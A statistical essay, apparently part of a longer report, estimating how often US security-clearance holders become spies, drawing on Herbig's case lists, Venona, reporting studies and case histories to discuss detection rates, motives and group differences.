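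Any rate for the years before 1980 is much less certain. Herbig lists 51 cleared people who began spying between 1947 and 1979, and this cohort is the least complete. GAO's comparison with 1975 implies the only headcount for those years, about 2.7 million people in the Defense Department and its contractors. If that figure held for all 33 years, the rate of known spies would be about 1 in 1.7 million a year. An average of 2 million would give 1 in 1.3 million, and 4 million would give 1 in 2.6 million. With 2.7 million as the average before 1980, the rate for all 138 cleared spies from 1947 to 2015 is also about 1 in 1.7 million a year.

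### Top Secret and lower clearances

Of the 37 cleared people who began between 1990 and 2015, 26 had Top Secret clearances and 11 had Secret clearances. In the late 2010s, about 1.4 million people held Top Secret clearances and about 2.8 million held Secret or Confidential ones. Using those headcounts, the known rates are 1 in 1.4 million a year for Top Secret and 1 in 6.6 million a year for the lower levels.

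But 1.4 million overstates the average number of Top Secret holders over the whole period. GAO's survey for 1993 found 768,089, and the number had reached 1,419,051 by October 2010, according to FAS. Allowing for growth between those dates, the average was about 1.1 million, which raises the yearly Top Secret rate to 1 in 1.1 million. The lower levels would then average about 2.9 million holders, with a yearly rate of about 1 in 6.8 million. On these figures, a Top Secret holder was about six times as likely as a Secret or Confidential holder to become a known spy.

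The gap between Top Secret holders and people with lower clearances was similar in the 1980s, but both rates were higher. Herbig's cohort for that decade contains 31 Top Secret holders and 19 people with lower clearances. The Defense Department and its contractors had 597,000 Top Secret holders in 1984, and the whole government excluding the CIA had about 671,000 in 1987. If an average of 700,000 people held Top Secret clearances and 3 million held lower ones, the yearly rates were about 1 in 230,000 and 1 in 1.6 million. The Top Secret rate is the highest known for any of these groups.

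GAO's count of convictions does not fit this pattern. Only 19 of its 80 convicted spies had access to Top Secret information. If that is right, the two rates for 1982 to 1999 were almost equal, at around 1 in 700,000 and 1 in 800,000. Those 19 are hard to reconcile with Herbig's figures, which include 31 in the 1980s cohort alone. The two sources may define Top Secret access differently, for example by the clearance a spy held when the spying began or at the time of arrest. Herbig's figures deserve more weight because they come from a list of named people, but the size of the gap between the two rates is less certain than the overall rate.

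### Counting only people with access

Everyone who is eligible adds person-years to the denominator, including people who never see a classified document. The number of people with access is a better denominator for an employer who wants to know how often people betray secrets they can reach. That number was about 70 percent of the eligible total every year from 2016 to 2019. If the share was the same from 1990 to 2015, the person-years fall from 104 million to 73 million, and the known rate rises from 1 in 2.8 million to about 1 in 2.0 million.

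This assumes that all 37 spies were in access when they began. Herbig records the level of clearance but not whether the person had been briefed, so a few may not have been in access. The 70 percent could also be too high for earlier years. Many of the people agencies removed in 2014 had no access, so the share in access was probably lower before then and the true rate a little higher.

Counting only people in access also narrows the gap between clearance levels. In 2019, 90 percent of Top Secret holders were in access, compared with only 59 percent of people with lower clearances. Applying those shares to 1990 to 2015 gives rates of about 1 in 1.0 million for Top Secret holders and 1 in 4.1 million for people with lower clearances, so the ratio drops from six to four.

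The choice of denominator matters even more for recent years. In the Defense Department's latest figures, less than half of the people eligible for access to classified information currently have it. As former employees accumulated in the system, the rate per eligible person would fall even if current employees were no more loyal than before.

### Over a 30-year career

For rates this low, the chance over a career is very nearly the yearly rate times the number of years. At the rate since 1990, about one in 94,000 people who held a clearance for 30 years would become a known spy. The table shows the same calculation for the other groups, counting everyone eligible.

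| Group | Known yearly rate | 95% range | Chance over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cleared, 1980s | 1 in 740,000 | 1 in 1.0 million to 1 in 560,000 | 1 in 25,000 |
| Top Secret, 1980s | 1 in 230,000 | 1 in 330,000 to 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 7,500 |
| Secret or Confidential, 1980s | 1 in 1.6 million | 1 in 2.6 million to 1 in 1.0 million | 1 in 53,000 |
| All cleared, 1990–2015 | 1 in 2.8 million | 1 in 4.0 million to 1 in 2.0 million | 1 in 94,000 |
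| Top Secret, 1990–2015 | 1 in 1.1 million | 1 in 1.7 million to 1 in 760,000 | 1 in 37,000 |
| Secret or Confidential, 1990–2015 | 1 in 6.8 million | 1 in 14 million to 1 in 3.8 million | 1 in 230,000 |

The ranges account for chance but not for errors in the headcounts. The last column is also calculated with a constant rate over 30 years, although the actual rate changed. Someone who held a Top Secret clearance from 1980 to 2009, with ten years at the higher rate and twenty at the lower one, had about a 1 in 16,000 chance of becoming a known spy.

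## How many betrayals are never discovered

The rate of 1 in 2.8 million a year since 1990 counts only spies whom the authorities found and whose cases became public by 2017. Correcting it requires knowing what fraction of spies are detected, which nobody has measured for any group of cleared people. Herbig says only that there are undoubtedly more cases that have not become public and "still more that have not been uncovered". The records of foreign intelligence services offer a partial check on the number of undiscovered spies, as does calculating how many hidden spies a high rate would require.

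### Why real cases are missing

Some spies go unnoticed for decades. *Be Aware*, an undated Military.com guide to how spies get caught, mentions Robert Lipka, a former National Security Agency employee. The FBI arrested him in 1996, 30 years after he left the agency and 22 years after his last contact with Soviet intelligence. If he had died in 1980, he might never have appeared on a public list of spies.

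Colleagues may see spying and mistake it for something else. Jerry Whitworth, a Navy communications specialist, belonged to John Walker's spy ring. *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern* (Wood and Marshall-Mies, 2003) reports that his colleagues watched him copy a sensitive communications line without authorization, saw classified papers in his locker, and knew he took such papers home. They assumed he was trying to keep up with his work, and none reported him before his arrest.

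In other cases, the government keeps a betrayal it has discovered secret from the public. Theodore Hall, a young physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets secrets of the atomic bomb. American codebreakers identified him from wartime Soviet telegrams, and the FBI questioned him in 1951, but he admitted nothing. Hall never stood trial because the telegrams were the only direct evidence and the government would not reveal in court that it could read them (Haynes and Klehr, 2017, *Venona*). The telegrams stayed secret until 1995, so for more than forty years a list compiled from open sources had no firm basis for including him.

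Counts of known spies also miss those still working undetected, as several Cuban agents did for years. The FBI arrested Ana Montes in September 2001, about sixteen years after she began spying, and Kendall and Gwendolyn Myers in 2009, about thirty years after Cuban intelligence recruited them. Marta Velazquez, whose indictment remained sealed until 2013, had introduced Montes to the Cubans in the 1980s. A count made in August 2001 would have missed all four. Herbig's 2017 list includes them but not Manuel Rocha, a former US ambassador to Bolivia, who pleaded guilty in 2024 to acting as an agent of Cuba. He had served Cuba for more than forty years.

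These losses compound. Suppose counterintelligence eventually notices half of all spies, four in five of those cases become public, and 85 percent of the public cases do so before the count ends. The detection fraction is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.85, or 34 percent.

Only the last of those three shares can be estimated from the list, by comparing its editions. The 2002 edition counted about 86 percent as many people for the 1980s as the 2017 edition did, and 71 percent as many for the 1990s, although the later edition's wider criteria explain some of the gap. If the 37 cleared people known to have begun since 1990 are a similar share of those who will eventually become known, the final number will be between 43 and 52. Even 52 would raise the known rate only to about 1 in 2 million. If the true rate is much higher, the difference must come from spies who are never found or whose cases stay secret.

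### How long the known spies lasted

Herbig records how long each person's espionage went on, with a separate category for those whom the authorities intercepted before they passed anything.

| Began spying | Intercepted first | Under 1 year | 1 to 5 years | 5 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 6 (9%) | 14 (20%) | 23 (34%) | 25 (37%) |
| 1980–1989 | 29 (39%) | 10 (13%) | 16 (22%) | 19 (26%) |
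| 1990–2015 | 19 (28%) | 14 (21%) | 22 (33%) | 12 (18%) |

The share of long careers has halved since the early Cold War, which Herbig calls "heartening" for counterespionage. Some of the decline may be real, but the table would show one even if spies were no easier to catch than before, because recent spies have had less time to spy for many years and then get caught. Someone who began in 2013 could enter the last column only if arrested in 2018 or later, after Herbig's project had ended, while someone who began in 1975 had more than forty years in which to be discovered.

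A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 100 people start spying in 1975 and another 100 start in 2010, and each has a 10 percent chance of being caught each year. By 2017 the authorities have caught 99 of the first group, 58 of them after at least five years, and 52 of the second group, 11 of them after at least five years. The share of caught spies who lasted at least five years falls from 59 to 21 percent, even though the yearly chance of being caught is the same for both groups. The other 48 people in the second group are missing from the table because they have not been caught.

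Such figures also don't show a spy's chances of getting caught, because they cover only people who were arrested. *Be Aware* reports that, of the cleared Americans arrested for espionage or attempted espionage over a 20-year period, 26 percent had not yet done any damage and 47 percent were in their first year. The guide presents this as support for "a strong likelihood of detection", but the percentages would be consistent with a low one. If 1,000 people spied and the authorities arrested 47 in their first year and 53 later, 47 percent of the arrests would come in the first year even though the other 900 spies were never caught.

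The same problem makes the durations in the table a poor guide to how many spies are active today, since any estimate of prevalence depends on how long betrayals last. The table understates the average duration if clumsy spies get caught early and careful ones never do. It could also overstate it, because some people probably spy once or twice, lose their nerve and stop, without leaving any record.

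### Warnings that nobody passes on

According to *Be Aware*, about half of the cleared Americans arrested for espionage were discovered through sources inside the foreign service they worked for, such as defectors. The fraction of betrayals detected therefore depends heavily on which foreign services American intelligence has penetrated. A spy for a service with no American source in it avoids one of the two main ways of getting caught, as does an insider who takes files for personal reasons with no foreign service involved.

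Coworkers are much better placed to notice something wrong, but they seldom report it. Wood and Marshall-Mies discussed the problem with officials at 20 government agencies and held focus groups with supervisors and employees. Participants said they would report a clear threat to security, but were reluctant to inform on colleagues over drinking, debt or other personal troubles. Reports do sometimes catch spies. A coworker of Jonathan Pollard, a Navy intelligence analyst who spied for Israel, saw him leave the building late on a Friday with a package of Top Secret material and get into a car with his wife. The coworker reported this, and investigators found that Pollard was removing large quantities of classified documents.

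In *Personnel Security Underreporting*, Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues (2019) tried to measure how often serious warnings are reported. Defense Department policy requires security managers to enter events such as arrests and failed drug tests in the department's central clearance database. The researchers took events from five other official data sources, mostly from 2014 to 2017, and used Social Security numbers to find the same people in the clearance database. They then checked for an incident report of a relevant type from around the time of each event.

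For most events, the study allowed an interval of up to six months after the event. For discharges, it allowed up to six months before, since the misconduct comes first, and for Army investigations, it allowed the same or the following calendar year. These results use the longest interval and include any relevant type of report.

| Event | Number | With a matching security report |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge for drugs | 20,875 | 35.0% |
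| Army criminal investigation | 78,484 | 33.8% |
| Discharge for criminal misconduct | 27,368 | 19.7% |
| Discharge for alcoholism | 2,957 | 19.1% |
| Alleged sexual assault | 9,523 | 18.8% |
| Arrest | 687 | 14.3% |
| Protection order | 182 | 10.4% |
| Positive drug test | 64,918 | 9.3% |
| Arrest warrant | 118 | 5.9% |

(The study prints 14.3 percent for warrants and protection orders as well, but its own counts, 7 of 118 and 19 of 182, give the lower figures here.)

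The study's main finding is that between 65 and 99 percent of events went unreported. The 99 percent figure is misleading because it counts a discharge as reported only if a report of one particular type was filed in the month before it. Discharges take months to process, and the triggering incident may be much older. Even under the loosest matching criteria, about two thirds of the best-reported events had no matching report. The unreported positive drug tests are especially striking because the laboratory sends each positive result directly to the person's commander, who has a duty to report it.

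Dickerhoof and colleagues measured how often events already known to some part of the system, such as a laboratory, the police or a commander, reached the clearance database. An undetected spy is someone about whom no office knows anything, or at least nothing that points to spying, so the study does not show that about 90 percent of spies go undetected. The sample also consists overwhelmingly of military personnel, and the researchers could not tell whether commanders had dealt with unreported incidents locally. The study does show that one of the channels through which investigators might learn of a troubled employee mostly fails. This is a reason to doubt that a very high fraction of spies are detected, but it is not enough to estimate the fraction.

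### What the other side's records reveal

The best way to test an estimate of the fraction of spies detected would be to compare the known spies with a complete list of a foreign service's agents. The closest thing to such a list for the United States comes from Venona, an American project to decipher telegrams that Soviet intelligence officers exchanged with Moscow in the 1940s. A Soviet error in preparing the cipher, which was supposed to be unbreakable, made some of the telegrams vulnerable. The Army's codebreakers began work in 1943 and could read parts of messages by 1946.

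According to Haynes and Klehr, the decrypts reveal 349 citizens, immigrants and permanent residents of the United States who had a covert relationship with Soviet intelligence. Most appear under cover names, and the government could not work out the real names of nearly 200. One of these was a Navy captain, known only as Donald, who worked for Soviet military intelligence and, as far as anyone in Washington knew, might since have become an admiral.

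The FBI had some names before the decrypts. In late 1945 Elizabeth Bentley, an American who had been a KGB courier and helped run its agents, went to the Bureau and accused several dozen government officials. If all of them belong among the 349, she had given the FBI between a tenth and a fifth of the total. After the decrypts, the government could name about 43 percent. Haynes and Klehr name only six people whom this evidence helped to prosecute, less than 2 percent of the 349, and one of the six was in Britain. The government eased the rest of the identified spies out of their jobs or neutralized them in other ways.

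Bentley's case helps explain why so few went to court. *Venona* (Benson and Warner, 1996) describes an FBI investigation that followed her leads across the country and produced no espionage prosecutions. The FBI could not use wiretaps as evidence and never caught the suspects handing over secrets. By then the Soviets had almost certainly realized there was a leak and had taken precautions.

A historian with only the court records would therefore have found about one in sixty of the people in the decrypts. That is too low to apply to recent decades, because the government has been much more willing to prosecute spies since the late 1970s. The 43 percent is more relevant, but the share of all Soviet agents whom the government could name was presumably lower, because many more agents were probably in the messages that nobody could read. The codebreakers read about half of the KGB's 1944 messages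 from New York to Moscow, 15 percent of those from 1943 and less than 2 percent of those from 1942. However, Theoharis cautions in *The Soviet Espionage Threat* that some of the official identifications are unreliable. Some of the 349 may have been friendly contacts who never knowingly betrayed anything.

Wartime conditions were also unusual. The Soviet Union was an ally with large official missions in the United States, and it could recruit through an American Communist Party that had at least 50,000 members before the war. Its agents often worked in networks, so one defector like Bentley could expose dozens of people. A modern spy who works alone may be harder to find, but also faces a counterintelligence system that barely existed in 1943. It isn't obvious which difference matters more.

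Even the codebreaking project had a spy in it. William Weisband joined the section working on Soviet messages in 1945 and apparently kept Moscow informed about the project. His employers suspended him only in 1950, after a former Soviet agent whom the decrypts had helped to identify named him as an old contact. The unit was small, secret and devoted to studying Soviet communications, yet it took about five years to find the Soviet agent on its staff.

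Two independent lists of spies would allow a better estimate, using a method that ecologists call capture–recapture. Suppose that one list has 40 names and another has 30, and 10 people appear on both. The first list has caught a third of the spies on the second, so it has presumably caught about a third of all spies, which implies a total of 120. The general formula is

total = (names on list A × names on list B) / names on both

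Of those 120 spies, 60 appear on at least one list, for a detection fraction of 50 percent.

A rough version of this comparison took place early in the Venona project. Benson and Warner report that the Army asked the FBI for cover names used by Soviet intelligence, and that few of the roughly 200 it received appeared in the translated messages. The lists were not a fair test, because the codebreakers had read only a small part of the traffic by then and the KGB sometimes changed its cover names. Julius Rosenberg, for instance, was first ANTENNA and then LIBERAL. Both problems could shrink the overlap and so make the number of unknown agents look huge. Capture–recapture can also make that number look too small, because a careless spy is more likely to appear on both lists, which inflates the overlap.

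Archives opened later have exposed spies, but they don't provide a usable estimate of the share of betrayals by cleared Americans that are never discovered. Rainer Rupp passed NATO documents to East Germany for more than a decade but was not arrested until 1993, after East Germany had ceased to exist and parts of its foreign intelligence files had reached the West. In 1992 the KGB archivist Vasili Mitrokhin defected to Britain with years of notes on secret files. The notes exposed Melita Norwood, a retired secretary who had given the Soviets material from Britain's atomic research. The Security Service knew this for years before the public learned of it in 1999, and she was never prosecuted.

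Both cases confirm that a spy can escape notice for an entire career. But people remember them because they were surprises, so they can't show what share of spies are detected. Calculating that share would require a full list of the agents active in a given year, including those the other side had already caught. East Germany's foreign intelligence service destroyed most of its files in 1990, and Mitrokhin could copy only the files he handled.

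### Working backwards from a high rate

Without a measured detection fraction, an analyst can assume a true rate and work out what it would imply. The table shows the results for the 104 million person-years and 37 known cleared spies from 1990 to 2015.

| Assumed true yearly rate | New spies, 1990–2015 | New spies per year | Undiscovered for each known spy | Detection fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
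| 1 in 1 million | 104 | 4 | 1.8 | 36% |
| 1 in 500,000 | 208 | 8 | 4.6 | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,040 | 40 | 27 | 3.6% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 2,080 | 80 | 55 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,400 | 400 | 280 | 0.36% |

At a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, a company with 1,000 trusted employees would expect one betrayal a decade, but 4 million cleared people would produce 400 new spies every year. If each spy lasted five years, about 2,000 would be active at any time. The yearly figure alone is more than the total number of Soviet contacts in all the Venona decrypts, which come from a period when Moscow was an ally and had tens of thousands of American Communists to recruit from.

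It would have been hard to miss 10,400 spies. In Herbig's latest cohort, 13 of the 56 people whose method is known began by contacting a foreign embassy, even though the FBI is widely known to watch embassy entrances and try to tap their phones. Undetected spies are probably more careful, but even if only one in ten of the 10,400 had contacted an embassy, there would have been about 1,000 such approaches in 26 years, and the FBI would have had to miss nearly 99 percent of them.

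Evidence from defectors counts even more strongly against such a high rate. A single source who could identify 1 percent of the 10,400 would have named about 100 spies, nearly three times as many as the 37 on record. Foreign services do keep their agents' identities from most of their own officers, and some known cases may still be secret. But sources inside those services have led to about half of the arrests of cleared Americans, which would be unlikely if they had heard of almost none of the spies who existed. A rate of 1 in 10,000 is therefore not credible for espionage on behalf of a foreign government.

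Many undiscovered cases are much harder to rule out among people who take secrets without giving them to a foreign service, because they don't approach embassies and no defector can name them. Harold Martin allegedly took secrets for two decades, and nobody knows how many other people have smaller collections at home. Employers who worry about copied files should not assume that such hoarding is as rare as spying.

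A rate of 1 in 100,000 for espionage is also hard to rule out. It would mean 40 new spies a year, divided among Russia, China, Cuba and any other recruiters, with 27 undiscovered for each known one. That seems too many, for the same reasons, but the embassy and defector arguments are ten times weaker at this rate. A source who could identify 1 percent of the spies would have named only about ten.

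It seems most plausible that between 10 and 50 percent of spies are detected. The low end is close to the share of the Venona contacts that Bentley could have given the FBI, and the high end is a little above the share that the government could name after reading the telegrams. This range is a judgment based on one unusual decade, not a statistical interval. For cleared Americans since 1990, it implies between 74 and 370 spies in total, or between about 3 and 14 new ones a year. Between about 1 in 1.4 million and 1 in 280,000 cleared Americans would then become spies each year.

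## Why rates differ between groups and periods

The rate of known spies among cleared Americans was nearly four times as high in the 1980s as it has been since, and it has been far higher among Top Secret holders than among people with lower clearances. Whether the average rate applies to another group depends on what causes these differences. They could come from who holds access, what foreign intelligence services want, or whom investigators choose to pursue.

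### The 1980s peak

In May 1985 Edward Buchanan, a student in Air Force training, offered to sell secrets to East Germany and the Soviet Union. He had no secrets yet but planned to start spying as soon as his Top Secret clearance came through. Air Force investigators arrested him within two weeks, and a court-martial sentenced him to 30 months.

Herbig attributes much of the unusual pattern of the 1980s to young military "wannabe" spies like Buchanan, who wanted money and usually failed. Of the 74 people who began spying in that decade, 41 were under 30, compared with 11 of the 67 who began later. Thirty-five were in uniform, 28 of them in the six lowest enlisted ranks. The authorities intercepted 39 percent of the 1980s group before they passed anything.

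But young amateurs explain only part of the peak. The table converts Herbig's totals into yearly averages, including people without clearances.

| Average per year | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who began spying | 2.1 | 7.4 | 2.6 |
| In uniform | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| Civilians | 1.0 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Passed information | 1.9 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Mainly for money | 0.9 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
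| Mainly for other motives | 1.2 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Approaches to the Soviet Union, Russia or the Eastern Bloc | 1.7 | 5.3 | 0.4 |
| Approaches to anyone else | 0.4 | 2.7 | 2.6 |

After 1989 the number of new spies in uniform fell by more than 80 percent, much more than the armed forces shrank. The number of new civilian spies also fell by half, so the 1980s peak was not purely military. Even excluding spies who failed to pass anything, the 1980s had about 2.4 times as many new spies per year as the later period.

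Money explains much more, since spies who acted mainly for money make up over three quarters of the difference between the 1980s and the years since. They may have become rarer because approaches to Moscow and its allies almost disappeared after the Cold War, while approaches to everyone else continued at nearly the same pace (last two rows). (A few people approached several countries, and each approach counts separately.) Herbig's wider criteria account for some of that steadiness, but without the 15 recent offenders who did not commit classic espionage, there would still be about two such approaches a year.

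The decline may be due more to the loss of an obvious buyer than to greater loyalty. In 1985, a sailor in debt who had stolen a manual would have known to call the Soviet embassy. After the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, the other possible buyers were more varied and did not always welcome an offer. Herbig also points out that governments can now steal secrets directly over computer networks, which could reduce their need for spies.

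More vigorous counterintelligence probably raised the 1980s count too. According to the FBI's history, its director William Webster expanded foreign counterintelligence in that decade, as new laws were making espionage trials easier. But those laws remained in force after 1990, so better detection cannot easily explain why the count then fell.

### Why people spied

Money made up 41 percent of all recorded motives in the first cohort, 45 percent in the second and 28 percent in the third. Herbig's summary describes these figures as percentages of people, but many people had several motives. The number of recorded motives per person rose from 1.5 in the first cohort to 2.0 in the third, which would have reduced money's share even if the same proportion of people had been motivated by it. The pattern is different when calculated as a share of people.

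| Share of people with this motive | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 60% | 78% | 55% |
| Divided loyalties | 25% | 24% | 45% |
| Disgruntlement | 25% | 30% | 30% |
| Ingratiation (wanting to please someone) | 9% | 16% | 33% |
| Recognition | 3% | 9% | 27% |
| Thrills | 15% | 14% | 7% |
| Coercion | 10% | 3% | 3% |

More than half of recent spies still wanted money. The share motivated by divided loyalties, which Herbig defines as putting another country or cause before the United States, rose from 24 to 45 percent of people. (The 22 percent in Herbig's summary is again a share of motives.) But the number of people who spied mainly for this reason fell from 1.3 a year in the 1980s to 0.9 a year since. Their share grew because the number spying mainly for money fell much faster.

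Ben-Ami Kadish, an engineer at an Army arsenal in New Jersey, took no payment for giving Israel access to classified documents. Between 1979 and 1985 he brought about 150 of them home, where an Israeli official photographed them in the basement. Kadish later told a judge he had thought he was helping Israel without harming the United States. Better pay would probably not have stopped him, and checking his bank account would not have exposed him.

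Ingratiation can be just as hard to detect from financial records. Benjamin Bishop, a 59-year-old defense contractor in Hawaii, began an affair with a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student he had met at a conference. He gave her classified information, including details of nuclear war plans, and used a masculine form of her name on his security forms to disguise it.

Herbig admits that ranking these motives is subjective, and spies tend to describe their own motives favorably after their arrest. Even a wish for money may hide another motive. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, first wanted $50,000 to clear his debts, but later said the money had mattered because it showed he was not a failure. Herbig summarizes the work of a psychiatrist who interviewed three convicted spies and concluded that an intolerable sense of failure usually lay behind the financial motive.

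Debt may be only a rough guide to risk. Herbig's sources reported debt trouble before the espionage for 68 of the 209 people on the list, about a third, but nobody has measured how many cleared people in the same years had similar money problems and stayed loyal.

### Volunteers and recruits

Most known spies offered their services. Of the 66 spies since 1990 for whom we know how they began, 39 (59 percent) volunteered, compared with 64 percent in the 1980s and about half in the early Cold War. Foreign intelligence services recruited only 16 of the other 27 since 1990, while friends recruited eight and relatives three.

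*Espionage by the Numbers*, a study of 148 convicted spies by Fischer, a researcher at the Defense Security Service, found that age and motive differed by how people became spies. Volunteers had a median age of 30 when they began, compared with 35 for people whom a foreign service recruited and 25.5 for those whom friends or family recruited. About 36 percent of volunteers were disgruntled or wanted revenge, compared with only one of the 25 people whom friends or family recruited. Most of those 25 had wanted to please the person who asked.

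The rate among employees in their 20s may not be unusually high, although Fischer concludes that they are the most vulnerable. Half of the 148 people studied were in the military, which employs many people in their 20s.

The share of volunteers among known spies may also be misleading. According to Fischer, the authorities caught almost 40 percent of volunteers in the act, but intercepted only 7 percent of recruits before they did damage. A volunteer has to make the first approach, often to an embassy that the FBI is watching, while a recruit starts out with a professional who knows how to avoid attention. If investigators eventually find half of all volunteers but only a quarter of recruits, the 39 volunteers and 27 recruits known since 1990 would imply totals of 78 and 108, which would make recruits the majority of all spies.

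A rate that comes mainly from volunteers measures how often people decide on their own to sell secrets. It is weak evidence about any group that foreign services pursue unusually hard, such as a few hundred people whom a capable service had chosen and spent years cultivating.

The recruitment of Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, shows how such cultivation works. Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana furniture importer working for a Chinese contact, met him at a party in 2006. Kuo took him to restaurants, paid for his gambling in Las Vegas and hinted at a partnership in a future consulting business. Kuo asked for documents only after this, beginning with unclassified ones. Bergersen believed the information was going to Taiwan, so a test of his feelings about China might have revealed nothing.

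Recruitment by friends and relatives creates clusters. Clyde Conrad, an Army sergeant in West Germany, ran a ring that supplied NATO war plans to Hungary, and four other soldiers in the ring began spying between 1983 and 1986. Such rings do not explain the 1980s peak. Excluding everyone recruited by a friend or relative leaves 6.2 new spies a year in the 1980s and 2.2 in the later period, almost the same ratio as before. Clusters can still give a single unit an alarming rate because of one persuasive person.

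### A small group with famous spies

FBI special agents are a small group with high clearances and secrets that Moscow has long wanted. Courts have convicted three of them of spying for Moscow while serving as agents. A Soviet émigré recruited Richard Miller in Los Angeles in 1984. He was convicted, won an appeal, and was convicted again at a retrial in 1990. Earl Pitts volunteered to spy in 1987 and pleaded guilty in 1997. Robert Hanssen volunteered in 1979 and pleaded guilty in 2001. This count excludes Douglas Tsou, an FBI translator who wrote to Taiwan's representatives, and Donald Sachtleben, who leaked to the press after he had retired as an agent.

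Headcounts are public for some of these years. *Growth in FBI Intelligence Officers Compared to Other Federal Staff* (2002), from TRAC, a data center at Syracuse University, gives yearly numbers of agents from 1992 to 2001, which total 107,661 agent-years. The Department of Justice's *Summary of Selected Employment Categories* lists 12,799 agents at the end of fiscal year 2008. For the remaining years, the table uses assumed averages of 7,000 agents before 1979, 9,000 from 1979 to 1991 and 12,800 after 2001.

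| Years counted | Agents who began spying | Agent-years | Known yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–1987 | 3 | 81,000 | 1 in 27,000 |
| 1979–2001 | 3 | 225,000 | 1 in 75,000 |
| 1947–2015 | 3 | 630,000 | 1 in 210,000 |
| 1992–2001 | 0 | 108,000 | below 1 in 36,000 (95% upper bound) |

The rate calculated from the same three men varies by a factor of almost eight, depending on which years are counted. The first row covers the years from the first betrayal to the last, so the cases determine the period and inflate the rate. The second row's period also depends on the cases, since it starts with a betrayal and ends with an arrest. The third row covers all the years in Herbig's list and is the fairest, though chance alone leaves a range from about 1 in 1.0 million to 1 in 72,000.

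At 1 in 210,000, FBI agents became known spies about eight times as often as the average clearance holder over the same period. But that average includes millions of people with only a Secret clearance, while agents hold Top Secret clearances. In the 1980s the known rate for all Top Secret holders was about 1 in 230,000 a year. At that rate, we would expect 0.4 spies from the FBI's roughly 90,000 agent-years in the decade. There were two, Miller and Pitts. The probability of two or more would be about 6 percent, which is low but doesn't rule out chance.

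That 6 percent applies only if someone picked the FBI without knowing about its spies. The 1980s had about 700,000 Top Secret holders, enough to fill almost 80 groups the size of the FBI's agent force. Even if all the groups had the same underlying rate, four or five would have had at least two known spies by chance. Anyone who calculated a rate for one of those groups because its cases were famous would get several times the average.

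There are also good reasons to think the FBI's true rate was higher. Hanssen and Pitts both worked in counterintelligence, so they knew what Moscow would pay for and how the Bureau hunted for spies. Both were active in late 1987, so about one agent in 4,500 was spying for the Soviets at that time. The risk among agents may well have been several times that of other Top Secret holders, but three cases are too few to establish this. An AI company that used 1 in 27,000 as the rate for its own staff, because they too are few and heavily targeted, would repeat the selection error.

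A similar calculation for the CIA is even less certain, because its headcount is secret and Herbig's appendix lists its staff only as civilians. At least four serving employees began spying between 1980 and 1999: Sharon Scranage, Aldrich Ames, Virginia Baynes and Harold Nicholson. If the agency had 20,000 staff, which is only a guess, that is about 1 in 100,000 a year. At the Top Secret rates for those decades, an agency that size would have had roughly one case. The difference suggests a higher rate at the CIA, but the CIA is another group that people think of because of its spies.

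### Country of birth

*Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is the largest published comparison by country of birth. Nowrasteh counted 1,485 people identified as spies on American soil from 1990 to 2019. Of these, 890 were foreign-born, 583 were born in the United States, and 12 were of unknown origin. The yearly rate was about 1 in 2.2 million for the foreign-born, nearly six times the rate of 1 in 13.1 million for the native-born.

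The study defines spies very broadly, counting fugitives and people awaiting trial as well as those convicted. More than half of the total, 815 people, had broken the Arms Export Control Act, which restricts the export of weapons and military technology. In 281 of those cases the beneficiaries were in Mexico, and were probably drug cartels or other criminals. Someone who smuggles rifles across the border has not betrayed an employer's trust, so he does not belong in a count of malicious insiders. Without the arms cases, 670 people remain, and the rates fall to 1 in 5.3 million for the foreign-born and 1 in 25.8 million for the native-born, which makes the foreign-born rate just under five times the native-born rate.

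Both rates are lower than the known rate for clearance holders, even though the study counts many more kinds of crime. This is because the denominator is the general population, including children, retirees and others who have never had access to valuable secrets. For foreigners, it also includes temporary visitors, and a tourist who stays for a week counts as much as a resident who stays all year. Visitors and residents are about equally numerous in the denominator, so leaving out visitors would roughly double the foreign-born rate. That would overcorrect, because some of the spies were visitors.

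Differences in access could instead exaggerate the gap between foreign-born and native-born people. Foreign-born people make up a large share of the scientists and engineers in American laboratories, and they are more likely to have business partners abroad. If they were twice as likely as native-born people to handle technology that a foreign buyer wants, access rather than loyalty would explain half of the gap. An employer needs the rate among people with the same access, which the study cannot provide.

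Enforcement also affects who gets counted. Nowrasteh warns that investigators find spies where they look for them, and that the government may ignore or quietly expel those who work for friendly countries. Of the 184 Chinese-born people in the study, 17 were identified before 2004 and 167 in the following 16 years. Both China's efforts to acquire technology and the U.S. government's interest in catching its agents grew in that time. In 2018 the Justice Department set up the China Initiative to find and prosecute Chinese espionage. It ended the initiative in 2022 after complaints that the program had created an appearance of bias.

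Enforcement bias alone could account for the whole gap only if foreign-born offenders were about five or six times as likely as native-born ones to be caught and charged. But smaller differences could combine to produce a similar gap, because their effects multiply. If foreign-born people were twice as likely to have relevant access, and offenders among them were two and a half times as likely to face charges, a fivefold gap could arise with no difference in willingness to spy.

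Defenders of such comparisons can reasonably reply that a flawed count is better than the alarming anecdotes officials usually offer. Nowrasteh published the full list of cases so that others could apply stricter definitions, and kept all the arms cases in the main total to avoid choosing among them. The gap remains when those cases are removed, so it is harder to attribute to gun smuggling.

Herbig's list provides a narrower test, because it covers only American citizens. Naturalized citizens made up 23 of the 67 people who began spying since 1990, or 34 percent, up from 16 percent in the 1980s. Seventeen of the 23 were motivated at least partly by divided loyalties, compared with 13 of the 44 born in the United States. The relative rate for naturalized citizens depends on what share of people in comparable positions were naturalized. If the share was 10 percent, they were almost five times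 as likely as others to become known spies, and if it was 20 percent, about twice as likely. Many of the 67 had no clearance, so even an exact count of naturalized clearance holders would not give the right denominator.

Fischer reports that 39 percent of the spies in the earlier study had foreign relatives, a substantially higher share than among cleared personnel generally. This is a weaker sign of risk than it may appear, because in most cases the relative played no part in the recruitment, and most of the relatives lived in or came from friendly countries.

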